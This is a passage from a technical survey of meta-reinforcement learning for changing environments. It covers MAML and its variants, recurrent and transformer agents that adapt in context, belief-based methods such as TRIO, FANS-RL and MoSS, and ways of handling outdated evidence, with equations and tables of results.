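A racing car with a single weight $\theta$, which sets how early it brakes, shows what this factor does. The best value of $\theta$ is 0 on a dry track and 1 on a wet one, and the same error gives nine times the loss on the wet track, so $L_{\text{dry}} = \tfrac12\theta^2$ and $L_{\text{wet}} = \tfrac92(\theta-1)^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one gradient step moves $\theta$ 90% of the way to its best value on the wet track, but only 10% of the way on the dry track.

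| Training method | Resulting $\theta$ | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both tracks | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| MAML without second derivatives | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Full MAML | 0.1 | 3.65 | 0.04 |

Ordinary training starts the car close to the wet setting, where mistakes are most serious. Full MAML starts it close to the dry setting, because a single weight update corrects most of the error in the wet. Before adapting, the MAML car performs worst of the three.

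Leaving out the second derivatives saves computation and may reduce quality only slightly. When Finn and colleagues did this on an image-recognition test with five classes and one example of each, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 48.7% for the full method, and network computation was about a third faster.

In reinforcement learning, nobody can differentiate the return directly, because it depends on dynamics that the agent doesn't know. MAML therefore estimates the gradient from $K$ sampled episodes:

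$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) .$$

A step along the estimated policy gradient makes the actions from high-return episodes more likely. The estimate holds only for the policy that collected the episodes, so each further step needs new episodes.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which had to run at a certain speed or in a certain direction. Both did well after two or three gradient steps. Fine-tuning a policy that had been trained on all the tasks in the ordinary way was much slower, and sometimes slower than starting from random weights. However, each gradient step used 20 episodes of 200 actions, or 40 episodes when the ant had to run in a certain direction. Three steps can therefore take 12,000 to 24,000 actions, during which the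 rules have to stay the same.

### Scoring the agent on the next task

MAML scores the agent in the same task in which it collected its experience, whereas Al-Shedivat and colleagues score it in the next task of the sequence. Their loss for a pair of consecutive tasks is

$$\mathcal{L}_{T_i, T_{i+1}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_i^{1:K} \sim \pi_\theta,\, T_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau_{i+1} \sim \pi_\phi,\, T_{i+1}} \big[ L_{T_{i+1}}(\tau_{i+1}) \big] ,$$

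where the agent builds $\phi$ from $K$ episodes in $T_i$ through $M$ gradient steps:

$$\phi^0 = \theta, \qquad \phi^m = \phi^{m-1} - \alpha_m \nabla L_{T_i}(\phi^{m-1}), \qquad \phi = \phi^M .$$

The outer loop trains the step sizes $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_M$ together with $\theta$, so it can learn updates that account for a trend. If a motor steadily loses strength, the best update moves the weights past those that suit the motor now, to those that will suit it in the next episode.

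Each adaptation starts again from $\theta$ rather than from the latest adapted weights. Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that training was unstable and often diverged when each adaptation continued from the previous one. Restarting also limits the influence of outdated experience, since the adapted policy depends only on $\theta$ and a small store of recent episodes.

The restart causes a difficulty when the agent is in use. During training, it can visit each task twice, first with $\pi_\theta$ to collect data and then with $\pi_\phi$ for the score. In use, it gets one visit and has to spend it acting with its latest adapted policy, so its data do not come from $\pi_\theta$, as the gradient at $\theta$ requires. Al-Shedivat and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. For a single gradient step,

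$$\phi_i = \theta - \alpha\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^k)}{\pi_{\phi_{i-1}}(\tau^k)}\, \nabla_\theta L_{T_{i-1}}(\tau^k) .$$

If an episode's actions were half as likely under the starting policy as under the adapted one, the episode gets a weight of 0.5. This weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the actions in the episode, so it can become extreme. If each of 500 actions is 1% more likely under the starting policy, the weight is about 145. To reduce the noise, the agents store and reuse their most recent episodes, 3 in the first experiment below and 75 in the second.

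### Failing legs and improving opponents

In the first experiment, a simulated six-legged robot earned rewards for running quickly in a fixed direction while two of its legs weakened in equal stages, from full strength in the first episode to none in the seventh. The researchers trained on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of legs and tested on the other three (the front, middle and back pairs), with 50 runs for each.

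The experiment compared the meta-learned updates with a policy that did not adapt, with tracking, and with RL², a recurrent agent that adapts through its memory. In the first episode, the meta-learned starting policy did worse than the others, much like the MAML car before its first step. It caught up after one or two episodes and was far ahead by the sixth and seventh. Tracking was no better than not adapting, and sometimes worse.

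This is good evidence that the method can anticipate a steady decline and apply what it has learned to new legs. But the legs failed on the same seven-episode schedule in training and testing, so the experiment did not test a faster or slower decline, or a leg that breaks suddenly.

The second experiment used RoboSumo, a simulated sumo contest between robots with four, six or eight legs, called Ant, Bug and Spider. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. The researchers adjusted the robots' masses until the three types were evenly matched. They also trained opponents in advance through self-play and saved a copy after every iteration. Each test lasted 100 rounds of three episodes, and after every round the researchers replaced the opponent with a later, stronger copy. The opponent had practised for 90 episodes between one copy and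 the next, while the agent had only three episodes per round to learn from.

The table shows the average percentage of wins over the last 25 rounds, when all the agents used recurrent networks of the same size.

| Agent | Opponent | RL² | Tracking | Meta-learned updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ant | 24.9 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| Ant | Bug | 21.0 | 15.6 | 34.6 |
| Ant | Spider | 24.8 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
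| Bug | Ant | 33.5 | 26.6 | 39.5 |
| Bug | Bug | 28.6 | 21.2 | 43.7 |
| Bug | Spider | 45.8 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Spider | Ant | 40.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 |
| Spider | Bug | 38.4 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| Spider | Spider | 33.9 | 42.2 | 46.7 |

The meta-learned updates came first in eight of the nine pairings. Across all nine, they won 43% of the time on average, compared with 33% for tracking and 32% for RL². The confidence intervals are wide and often overlap, so the pattern across pairings is stronger evidence than any single row.

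The researchers then varied the number of episodes per round from 3 to 90. Above about 50, tracking learned to compete with opponents it had never met in training. The meta-learned rule performed almost the same however much data it had, probably because it always takes three steps of fixed size from the same starting weights. More episodes make the direction of those steps more accurate but do not move the weights any further, whereas tracking keeps building on its earlier updates. Al-Shedivat and colleagues suggested that updates that become more flexible as data accumulate could overcome the problem, but they left this to later work.

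The researchers also ran a tournament among 105 agents with different bodies, networks and adaptation methods. The two highest-rated agents both used meta-learned updates. When the researchers repeatedly removed losers from a larger population and duplicated winners, the meta-learners came to dominate within ten generations. However, tournament rounds lasted three episodes, the condition that suits meta-learning best.

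In the main RoboSumo tests, the opponent improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent did. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to opponents that learn from interacting with the agent. Its outer loop accounts for how the agent's behaviour affects both its own later updates and those of the other agents. The basic version needs access to the other agents' weights during training, but a variant uses an estimate of them instead.

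### Adapting a model of the dynamics

All these agents learn from rewards, and one episode yields little information about which of its hundreds of actions helped. A model that predicts the next state can learn from every single step, because the agent soon observes whether the prediction was right. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) used this in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They apply MAML to a model $\hat p_\theta$ of the dynamics and treat each moment as a potentially new task. At time $t$, the last $M$ steps adapt the model:

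$$\theta'_t = \theta + \psi\, \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1} \log \hat{p}_\theta(s_{m+1} \mid s_m, a_m) ,$$

where $\psi$ is the step size. During meta-training, the outer loop scores $\theta'_t$ on its predictions for the next $K$ steps. During use, a planner simulates many possible sequences of actions with the adapted model and executes the first action of the best plan. The agent then resets the model to $\theta$ and repeats the whole process at the next step.

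This agent needs no signal that the environment has changed, because it adapts using only the last $M$ steps. In the half-cheetah simulations, $M$ and $K$ were both 32. The method assumes that the rules stay the same within each such window, and it must adapt again every time an old regime returns. Because the designers give the planner its reward function, the method handles changes in dynamics but cannot discover a change in rewards.

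The simulated tests included joints that failed in the middle of a run, hills steeper than any in training, and a pier of floating blocks. One comparison model was trained in the ordinary way but took the same kind of gradient step during use. It handled unfamiliar conditions better than a model whose weights stayed fixed, but did worse than that model when it had to adapt fast. The meta-trained model beat both in every test, so the benefit came from preparing the weights for the update, not merely from updating them.

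Meta-training used the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience, while the methods that learn a policy directly used about two days, roughly 16 to 32 times as much. The paper also gives a figure of 1,000 times less data, however. With their extra data, the policies trained with ordinary MAML did about as well on the half-cheetah and better on the ant.

Nagabandi and colleagues also tested a small six-legged robot that moves fast and unpredictably. It ran in a motion-capture room while an external computer sent it commands by radio ten times a second. The researchers collected about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces, which were carpet, styrofoam and turf. Adaptation made little difference. Across 12 combinations of surface and path, the robot followed the path more accurately with the adaptive model in five, more accurately with the ordinary model in six, and equally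 well with both in one.

The researchers then removed a leg, put the robot on slopes, gave it a load to pull, and added errors to its position measurements, none of which had occurred in training. The adaptive model followed its paths much more closely than the frozen model or the one that took gradient steps without having been prepared for them. This is stronger evidence than the simulations, because the experimenter cannot control real friction and wear. The training data still mattered. In a separate simulation of a robot arm under external forces, the model trained on the widest range of forces did best, and the one trained without any did worst.

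*Double Meta-Learning for Data Efficient Policy Optimization in Non-Stationary Environments* (Aghapour and Ayanian, 2020) tries to combine the advantages of learning a model and learning a policy. The task was to land a simulated spacecraft in wind whose speed varied from run to run. The model-based version of MAML converged after about 40 training iterations. The version that learned a policy directly needed about 140 but ended with better landings. The combined method trains both the model and the policy until the model converges, then finishes training the policy on data simulated by the model. It performed almost as well as the direct policy version with far less real experience.

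### Noise, sparse rewards and the cost of training

A policy gradient estimated from a few episodes is mostly noise, and halving the noise takes four times as many episodes. Beck and colleagues note that a single update can even make the policy worse, and that methods that adapt by policy gradient are generally a poor fit for problems where the agent has to adapt at every step or within very few episodes. In their kitchen example, a robot that learns by policy gradient may touch a hot stove several times before it learns not to, whereas an agent with memory can learn to stop after the first time.

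Noise is also a problem in the outer loop. The exact gradient for the shared weights includes a term that credits the starting policy for collecting data that led to a good update. Al-Shedivat and colleagues include this term, but the original MAML leaves it out, which biases training. Beck and colleagues report that the term is often so noisy that training goes better without it.

Sparse rewards make the problem worse. If the starting policy succeeds in 1% of episodes and earns nothing otherwise, a batch of 20 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no successes. The estimated gradient is then zero and the agent learns nothing from the batch. The RoboSumo agents avoided this because they also received rewards for approaching the opponent, pushing it and staying near the centre of the ring. They still received these rewards during the tests, so their results do not apply to a setting where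 the only feedback is a win or a loss.

In Al-Shedivat and colleagues' experiments, computing second derivatives made training about ten times slower than the alternatives. Training was also sensitive to the speed of change. One agent trained against a learning opponent reached a non-negative reward only if the opponent made no more than four updates per iteration.

MAML also struggles when tasks vary widely. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, Atamuradov (2025) used MAML to train a simulated robot arm on tasks such as opening a door and pressing a button. The arm succeeded in 21.0% of attempts on the training tasks and 13.2% on five new ones. Nearly all the success on new tasks came from closing a door (42%) and sweeping an object into a hole (20%), which both resembled training tasks. On some tasks, a second or third gradient step lowered performance,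 probably because training had optimized performance after the first step.

These low scores are not specific to weight updates. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised version of the same benchmark, reports no statistical difference between MAML and RL². The benchmark may also be a poor test of adaptation. In *METTA*, the agent updates a neural memory within each episode. These updates gave almost no benefit on ML10, where the agent can observe the goal and only has to recognize the type of task. But switching them off caused a large drop in performance in a maze where the agent had to gather the evidence by moving around.

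An inner loop that uses gradient updates is an ordinary learning algorithm, so it can keep improving on a task unlike any in training if it has enough data and can take enough steps. Beck and colleagues consider this the main reason to prefer such methods when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. The RoboSumo agents gave up much of this advantage by stopping after three steps.

### Cheaper updates

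Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce the data or computation needed for training or adaptation. *Coreset-Based Task Selection for Sample-Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on a weighted subset of tasks, chosen so that their gradients differ as much as possible. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) uses Reptile instead of MAML to control machines whose physical parameters are uncertain. Reptile takes several ordinary training steps in each task and then moves the shared weights part of the way towards the result, without computing second derivatives.

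Other methods change fewer numbers during use. The agent in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) keeps its network fixed and applies gradient steps only to a short vector that represents its belief about the dynamics. The outer loop trains both the network and the vector's starting value. The network could learn to predict the same constant for every outcome, which would make the inner loss zero and leave nothing to learn from. The outer loop counteracts this when the task is ambiguous enough that the policy needs an informative belief.

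Whether to reset the weights depends on what is changing. In *MetaPusher* (2026), a robot pushes unfamiliar objects and takes a gradient step after each push, starting from the weights it has already adapted. This makes sense because the object stays the same, so earlier pushes remain valid evidence. The robot of Nagabandi and colleagues could lose a leg at any moment, so its earlier experience might no longer apply.

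Some robotics researchers have dropped gradient steps during use altogether. *VertiAdaptor* (2026), on driving over steep and uneven ground, gives heavy computation and convergence problems on board as reasons. It uses function encoders, which describe the dynamics as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

$$\hat f(s, a) = \sum_{j} c_j\, g_j(s, a) .$$

During use, only the coefficients $c_j$ change. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) updates them with recursive least squares, a standard formula that adjusts the best fit after each new observation. In simulations and on a wheeled robot, this method adapted faster and more accurately than MAML. However, its predictions took longer to compute, so the robot could correct its course less often. The robot also drove only at moderate speeds, where differences between surfaces matter less. Finally, the method can adapt only to dynamics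 that some combination of the learned functions can represent.

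## How do agents adapt without changing their weights?

A policy-gradient update needs several episodes of data, so it comes too late when the rules change mid-episode. An agent can respond faster by keeping its weights fixed and updating only its memory, which researchers call in-context adaptation. In one design, a single network learns what to remember and how to use it. In another, a separate network estimates the hidden properties of the environment and passes the estimate to the policy.

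### A memory that works as a learning algorithm

The best-known version of the single-network design is *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which stands for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow algorithm is the outer loop, which trains the weights of a recurrent network, and the fast one is whatever procedure the trained network carries out in its memory. The bandit network that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained in the same year works much the same way.

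At each step, the network receives the state $s_t$, its previous action and reward, and a flag $d$ that marks the end of an episode. It updates its memory $h$ and chooses an action:

$$h_t = g_\theta(h_{t-1},\, s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t) .$$

In the hardest test, the agent had to find a target in a maze using only pictures of what was in front of it. Reaching the target earned 1, each step cost 0.04, and hitting a wall cost 0.001. A trial consisted of two episodes in the same maze:

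1. The program picks a maze and clears the network's memory. The network receives its first picture, with placeholder values for the missing action and reward.
2. The network chooses a move. At the next step it receives the new picture together with that move and its reward, so its memory can record which corridors it has tried.
3. The first episode ends when the agent reaches the target or after 250 steps. The flag changes to 1 and the agent goes back to a starting position, but the network keeps its memory.
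4. In the second episode, the agent can use what it remembers to take a shorter route.
5. The program clears the memory and picks another maze. After a batch of such trials, the outer loop adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per trial.

The agent's weights don't change within a trial. The objective doesn't explicitly reward exploration, but as Hoppmann and Scholz point out, the agent has to explore because finding out about the task early raises its rewards in later episodes.

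Duan and colleagues trained the agent on 1,000 small mazes and tested it on 1,000 others. In its best training run, it found the target in over 99% of episodes, taking an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. In larger mazes than it had trained on, the average fell from 180 steps to 152. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Results also varied greatly with the random starting weights. When the agent continued for five episodes in a small maze, it needed 43 to 44 steps in each of the last three, so its memory still worked for more episodes than it had trained on but brought no further improvement.

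The RL² paper also compares the method with hand-designed algorithms on bandits and on small random decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions. The table shows the average total reward.

| Problem | RL² | Best hand-designed method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 arms, 10 pulls | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 438.9 | 463.7 |
| Random process, 10 episodes | 156.2 | 150.2 |
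| Random process, 100 episodes | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 |

RL² did best in short trials, where it helps to stop exploring early, and fell behind in long ones. To find out why, the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, the strongest method with 50 arms and 500 pulls. The network then performed as well as the index, so it was capable of the better strategy, but outer-loop training had not produced it.

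In all these tests, the task stayed fixed for the whole trial, so the agent had no reason to learn that a remembered target might have moved. The program also cleared the agent's memory at the start of each new maze, a signal that an agent in a changing environment doesn't get.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network has to squeeze its whole history into a memory of fixed size. A transformer instead receives the history itself, or as much of it as fits into its context window, and can look back at individual steps. Run and Ding write the resulting policy as

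$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed},$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation and $C_t$ is the context. The context may contain recent steps, older episodes, demonstrations, or summaries. A program has to select and format this material because the window is limited.

Engineers can train such a transformer to maximise reward, as in RL². Another approach, algorithm distillation, records the full learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and trains the transformer to predict the next action in them. Since the recorded behaviour gets better over time, the transformer learns to imitate the improvement as well as the actions.

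In a changing environment, a transformer's direct access to past steps can help if an old regime returns while the relevant steps are still in the window. Until then, those steps remain alongside the current evidence and can mislead the policy. The transformers in Genewein and colleagues' coin-tossing experiments learned to handle this from training sequences that contained switches.

### A belief that the policy can read

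In the second design, an encoder turns the history $\tau_{:t}$ into an explicit belief about a hidden description $z$ of the task, usually a normal distribution. The policy then acts on both the state and this belief:

$$q_\phi(z \mid \tau_{:t}) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \sigma_t^2), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, \mu_t, \sigma_t) .$$

If $z$ is the grip of a racing track, $\mu_t$ is the agent's best estimate of it and $\sigma_t$ is the agent's uncertainty. When $\sigma_t$ is high, the policy can brake early or test the grip on a straight.

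*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the encoder needs its own training goal when the policy's rewards do not train it, as is the case in many of these methods. Designers who know the hidden properties of each training task can train the encoder to predict them. Otherwise, they add a decoder that predicts states and rewards from $z$. The decoder can do this well only if $z$ captures what distinguishes one task from another. The agent does not need the decoder after training.

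Many early encoders assumed a fixed task. PEARL, a method from 2019, treats the steps it has seen as an unordered collection and keeps its estimate constant during each episode. Suppose a robot's target speed was 1 for 90 steps and has been 3 for the last 10. An encoder that gives all 100 steps equal weight will estimate a speed of about 1.2, which is wrong for both periods. In a changing environment, the encoder has to take the order of events into account and update its estimate while the agent is acting. It can also try to predict how the hidden properties will change.

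### TRIO: forecasting the next task

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli, 2021) addresses the forecasting problem. Its method, TRIO, assumes that a vector of hidden parameters $\omega$ describes each task and stays constant during an episode. The designers can choose $\omega$ during training, so they know its true value then, but they do not need to know how it will change once the agent is in use.

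TRIO prepares for this by training under many different priors. For each training task, it draws a prior $p_z$, which may be vague or precise, and then draws $\omega$ from that prior. The encoder receives the prior and the record of the episode, and produces a belief $q$ with mean $\mu$ and variances $\Sigma$. Its loss is

$$\sum_i \Big( \lVert \mu_i - \omega_i \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr} \Sigma_i + \frac{\lambda}{H_i}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i \,\Vert\, p_{z_i}) \Big) .$$

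The first term penalizes wrong estimates, and the second penalizes uncertainty. The third keeps the belief close to the prior, but less strongly when the episode length $H_i$ is large, because longer episodes provide more evidence. The encoder also trains on episodes in which the agent acted on a wrong prior, since forecasts will sometimes be wrong.

When deployed, TRIO records its estimate of $\omega$ after every episode. It then models these estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that draws a flexible curve through noisy points and gives a margin of error for its predictions. The prediction for the next episode becomes the new prior, so the agent can start that episode with a good guess before seeing any evidence from it.

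Poiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated minigolf course where the friction of the ground changed from task to task. The agent lost 1 point for each stroke that fell short and 100 for hitting the ball past the hole. In one sequence of tasks, the friction rose and fell smoothly, as it might with the seasons. In the other, it climbed from about 0.31 to 0.71 over 50 tasks and then suddenly dropped back, as if someone had repaired the course. The researchers trained 20 policies and tested each one 50 times.

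In the smooth sequence, TRIO did as well as an oracle that knew the distribution of the next task's friction. In the other sequence, it failed only after repairs, when it still expected high friction and hit the ball past the hole, but it recovered within a few episodes. A ball rolls about 2.3 times as far at a friction of 0.31 as at 0.71. RL² and VariBAD (an encoder method for fixed tasks) treated each task as new and began with gentle strokes to test the ground. This worked when friction was low but wasted strokes when it was high.

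Poiani and colleagues also tested TRIO on two simulated robots, one with a changing target speed and one with a moving goal. TRIO again did best, apart from short drops in performance after sudden changes. In one sequence, the target speed jumped from 0.15 to 1.125 and later fell to 0.75. TRIO's performance dropped only at the first change. At the second, the robot detected the new target while it was still accelerating towards the old one.

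A variant of TRIO uses Thompson sampling, drawing one value of $\omega$ from the belief and acting as if that value were correct. This variant did best on the target-speed task but much worse in the smooth minigolf sequence, where small errors in the estimated friction sent the ball past the hole. An agent that takes its whole belief into account can play more safely when a mistake would have serious consequences.

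### FANS-RL: separating what changes

TRIO needs to know the true parameters of its training tasks. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, drop this requirement. Their method, FANS-RL, learns separate hidden "change factors" for the dynamics, $\theta^s$, and for the rewards, $\theta^r$. It also learns which parts of the state each factor affects. For part $i$ of the state, the model is

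$$s_{i,t} = f_i\big(c_i^{s} \odot s_{t-1},\; c_i^{a} \odot a_{t-1},\; c_i^{\theta} \odot \theta_t^s,\; \varepsilon_{i,t}\big) ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise and each $c$ is a list of zeros and ones that switches inputs off or on. On a racing track, a factor for rain would affect the car's speed and direction but not its fuel gauge. If the organisers changed the scoring at the same time, the agent could revise $\theta^r$ and leave its estimate of the grip alone. The policy uses only those factors and parts of the state that can eventually influence the reward.

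A second set of equations predicts each factor's next value from the current values. Training rewards the model for predicting accurately, switching off as many inputs as possible, and keeping changes in the factors smooth. Feng and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about cause and effect, enough data reveal which parts of the state are affected by change, even though the factors stay hidden.

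The table shows average final returns (higher is better) over 10 runs with two simulated robots, a half-cheetah and a four-legged "minitaur". SAC is a standard algorithm that doesn't infer the task, LILAC represents all changes with one shared vector, and the oracle is given the true changes.

| What changes | SAC | LILAC | TRIO | VariBAD | FANS-RL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: wind, between episodes | −113.4 | −70.1 | −76.0 | −75.5 | −32.6 | −24.4 |
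| Cheetah: wind, within episodes | −107.5 | −72.9 | −84.4 | −65.1 | −54.0 | −48.2 |
| Cheetah: target speed | −131.5 | −60.1 | −53.1 | −61.0 | −38.7 | −10.9 |
| Cheetah: wind and target speed | −105.3 | −45.6 | −52.6 | −38.6 | −36.2 | −15.2 |
| Minitaur: mass, within episodes | −9.6 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 44.9 |
| Minitaur: mass and target speed | −8.7 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 21.5 | 40.2 | 43.0 |

FANS-RL came first in every row. Separate factors should help most when dynamics and rewards change together, and they helped most in that case with the minitaur. But with the half-cheetah, the lead over VariBAD and LILAC in that case was not statistically significant. When Feng and colleagues removed one component at a time, performance fell most without the separate factors.

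The comparison favours FANS-RL in one respect, because it keeps training its model and policy while the agent acts and so learns from the same pattern of changes on which it is scored. FANS-RL is therefore not strictly a fixed-weight method, although it responds to each change by updating its factors. For sudden changes, it also needs their timing in advance, because it revises the factors only at those steps. It cannot handle a new kind of change either. If it built its model in an environment where only gravity varied, it will do badly when the wind starts to vary.

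### Reacting within an episode

Several methods from the Technical University of Munich rely on noticing changes quickly rather than forecasting them. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary and Dynamic Environments* (2023) represents tasks with a mixture of normal distributions, so that different kinds of task, such as running and jumping, form separate clusters. The agent successfully handles task changes during an episode.

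*Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Nonstationary and Nonparametric Environments* (Bing, Knak and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related method called TIGR. Its encoder reads only recent steps and makes a new estimate of the current task at every step. Bing and colleagues tested it on a half-cheetah with eight kinds of task, including running backwards, standing up and doing a front flip. Earlier methods needed three to ten times as much training data as TIGR, but this figure doesn't measure how soon the agent recovers from a change. Bing and colleagues assume a minimum interval between changes, for example 50 steps, because the agent needs some evidence from a new task before it can recognize it.

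MoSS, which Wang, Bing and colleagues (2023) describe in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning*, uses the belief from each step as the prior for the next. Its decoder is trained to predict only the next state and reward, so the encoder can revise its belief about the task partway through an episode. VariBAD's decoder is trained to predict all past and future steps of the episode from the current belief, which makes sense only if the task stays the same.

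The researchers tested MoSS on three tasks in which a robot's target speed or direction could change during the episode. Every 100 steps, the target changed with probability 0.5, so each target lasted 200 steps on average. The random timing prevented the agent from memorizing a schedule. MoSS outperformed RL², PEARL and VariBAD, although it was scored on its first episode and the others had two or three episodes to adapt. But changes came only at multiples of 100 steps and affected only the goal, so the tests do not cover rapid changes or changes in dynamics.

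An appendix to the preprint compares MoSS with a version that updates its belief only after each episode. That version did worse even in its third episode, although the tasks never changed, so frequent updates are useful in fixed tasks too. They also make the policy less dependent on a full description of its uncertainty. When the policy received a single random draw from the belief instead, performance fell only slightly, probably because a bad draw affects just one step.

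The later *TIMRL* (Qi, Li and Huang, 2025) uses a transformer to identify which cluster the current task belongs to. Unlike MoSS, it needs labelled tasks to train the transformer, so the designers have to know the categories in advance.

The methods make quite different assumptions about how changes arise:

| Method | What training requires | When the rules may change | How they may change |
|---|---|---|---|
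| RL² | A supply of tasks | Whenever they changed in training | In ways similar to training |
| TRIO | True hidden parameters of each task | Between episodes | Along a path that a curve can follow |
| FANS-RL | Experience of the changing environment | Continuously, or at known steps | Through known kinds of change, each predictable from current values |
| TIGR | A supply of tasks | Within an episode, after a minimum interval | Between familiar kinds of task, in any order |
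| MoSS | A supply of tasks | In principle at any step | Between tasks similar to training, in any order |

### When old evidence misleads

Stale evidence can mislead all these agents. Suppose an arm of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.8, and an agent estimates this probability by averaging its past rewards. The typical error is 0.13 after 10 pulls and 0.04 after 100, so a longer history helps. Then the probability drops to 0.2. Ten pulls later, the average over all 110 pulls is still about 0.75, whereas the average over the last ten is about 0.2. If the probability later returns to 0.8, the first 100 pulls are again the agent's best evidence.

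The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent steps. The switching arms from earlier in the report show how window length matters. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, so every result is evidence about both arms. An agent that prefers the arm favoured by most results in its window behaves as follows.

| Window | Losses in a row before it switches, after a long winning run | Share of a stable period in which it prefers the wrong arm |
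|---|---|---|
| 5 pulls | 3 | 5.8% |
| 11 pulls | 6 | 1.2% |
| 21 pulls | 11 | 0.1% |

Discounting gives old evidence less and less weight instead of cutting it off. If each result counts 0.9 times as much after every further pull, seven straight losses outweigh an earlier winning run of any length. Discounting and windows have the same weakness as a fixed learning rate, because the best setting depends on how often the environment changes. TRIO's designers suggest a window mainly to save computation, since the list of past tasks otherwise keeps growing.

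Change detection avoids this compromise during stable periods. The agent uses its full history until a statistical test signals a change, and then starts again. If four straight losses trigger the alarm, an agent on the good arm gets a false alarm about once in 780 pulls, while one on the bad arm gets a correct alarm after about 7. This works well for sudden switches, but a slow drift may never trigger the alarm. A full restart also discards knowledge that is still correct. For example, a driver who notices rain should forget the old braking points but remember the layout of the track. A network can also learn to restart, as Chen and colleagues' transformer did by imitating MASTER.

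Filtering selects the past experience that still fits the present. If the selection rule keeps the episodes with the highest returns, it will keep a record lap from a dry day, which is dangerous to imitate in the rain. Run and Ding argue that such systems should check whether evidence is valid under the current rules, not just whether it is similar or successful. For a racing car, this means comparing how the car responded to braking, because two corners can look the same but differ in grip.

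With retrieval, an agent stores old experience separately and recalls it when it seems relevant. Unlike windows and discounting, retrieval can preserve experience from a regime that ended long ago. It can also recall experience from the wrong regime, so it needs the same validity check as filtering.

Little direct evidence shows which remedy works best. Run and Ding note in their 2026 survey that many tests measure only performance on new tasks or the benefit of a longer history. Neither result shows whether an agent can reject outdated evidence, and researchers have no shared standard for reporting this ability.

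### Testing both forgetting and remembering

Ten levers are enough to build the two tests that Run and Ding ask for. At any time, exactly one lever pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and the agent knows this. Lever 3 pays for 50 pulls, then lever 7 pays for 50 pulls and stops. In the recovery test, lever 3 then starts paying again. In the discarding test, one of the eight levers that have never paid starts paying instead.

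One agent wipes its memory after a change and tries the other nine levers in random order. Another first tries the lever that gave a reward before. The table shows how many pulls each agent wastes on average, including the pull that reveals the change.

| Test | Agent that wipes its memory | Agent that tries the old winner first |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery: lever 3 pays again | 5 | 1 |
| Discarding: a new lever pays | 5 | 5.5 |

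The agent that remembers saves four pulls in the recovery test and loses half a pull in the discarding test. Its habit of trying lever 3 first helps on average if the old regime returns more than one time in nine, which is how often lever 3 would win by chance. An agent that kept going back to lever 3 after it had failed would still do perfectly in the recovery test, and only the discarding test would reveal the problem. An agent that remembers only its last 20 pulls would do reasonably well in the discarding test, but by the time lever 7 stopped giving rewards, it would have forgotten that lever 3 ever gave any.

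The recovery test works only if the agent learned the relevant fact during use. In one of the MoSS experiments, a half-cheetah switches between running forwards and backwards, so old regimes return. But the policy's weights already contain both skills from training, so the agent only has to recognize which one it needs, without remembering anything from the earlier regime. By contrast, the agent can store the location of a target in a new maze, or the number of the winning lever, only in its memory.

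In TRIO's minigolf experiment, the course was repaired every 50 tasks, yet the agent failed to predict the repairs. Its record of past estimates contained evidence of when the next repair would come, but its forecasting method could not use it. The method fitted a curve made up of a smooth component, a straight line and noise, which could not represent a repeating cycle.

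## When is an experiment worth its cost in a changing environment?

An agent can get some evidence about a change without giving up any reward. A robot with a weakening leg learns about the leg by running, which it would do anyway. In other cases the agent has to give up reward to find out, by trying an action that it expects to be worse than the best one it knows. The agent with ten levers had to search once its lever stopped giving reward. If the lever's reward had only halved, the agent would first have had to decide whether a search was worthwhile.

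### Adding the belief to the state

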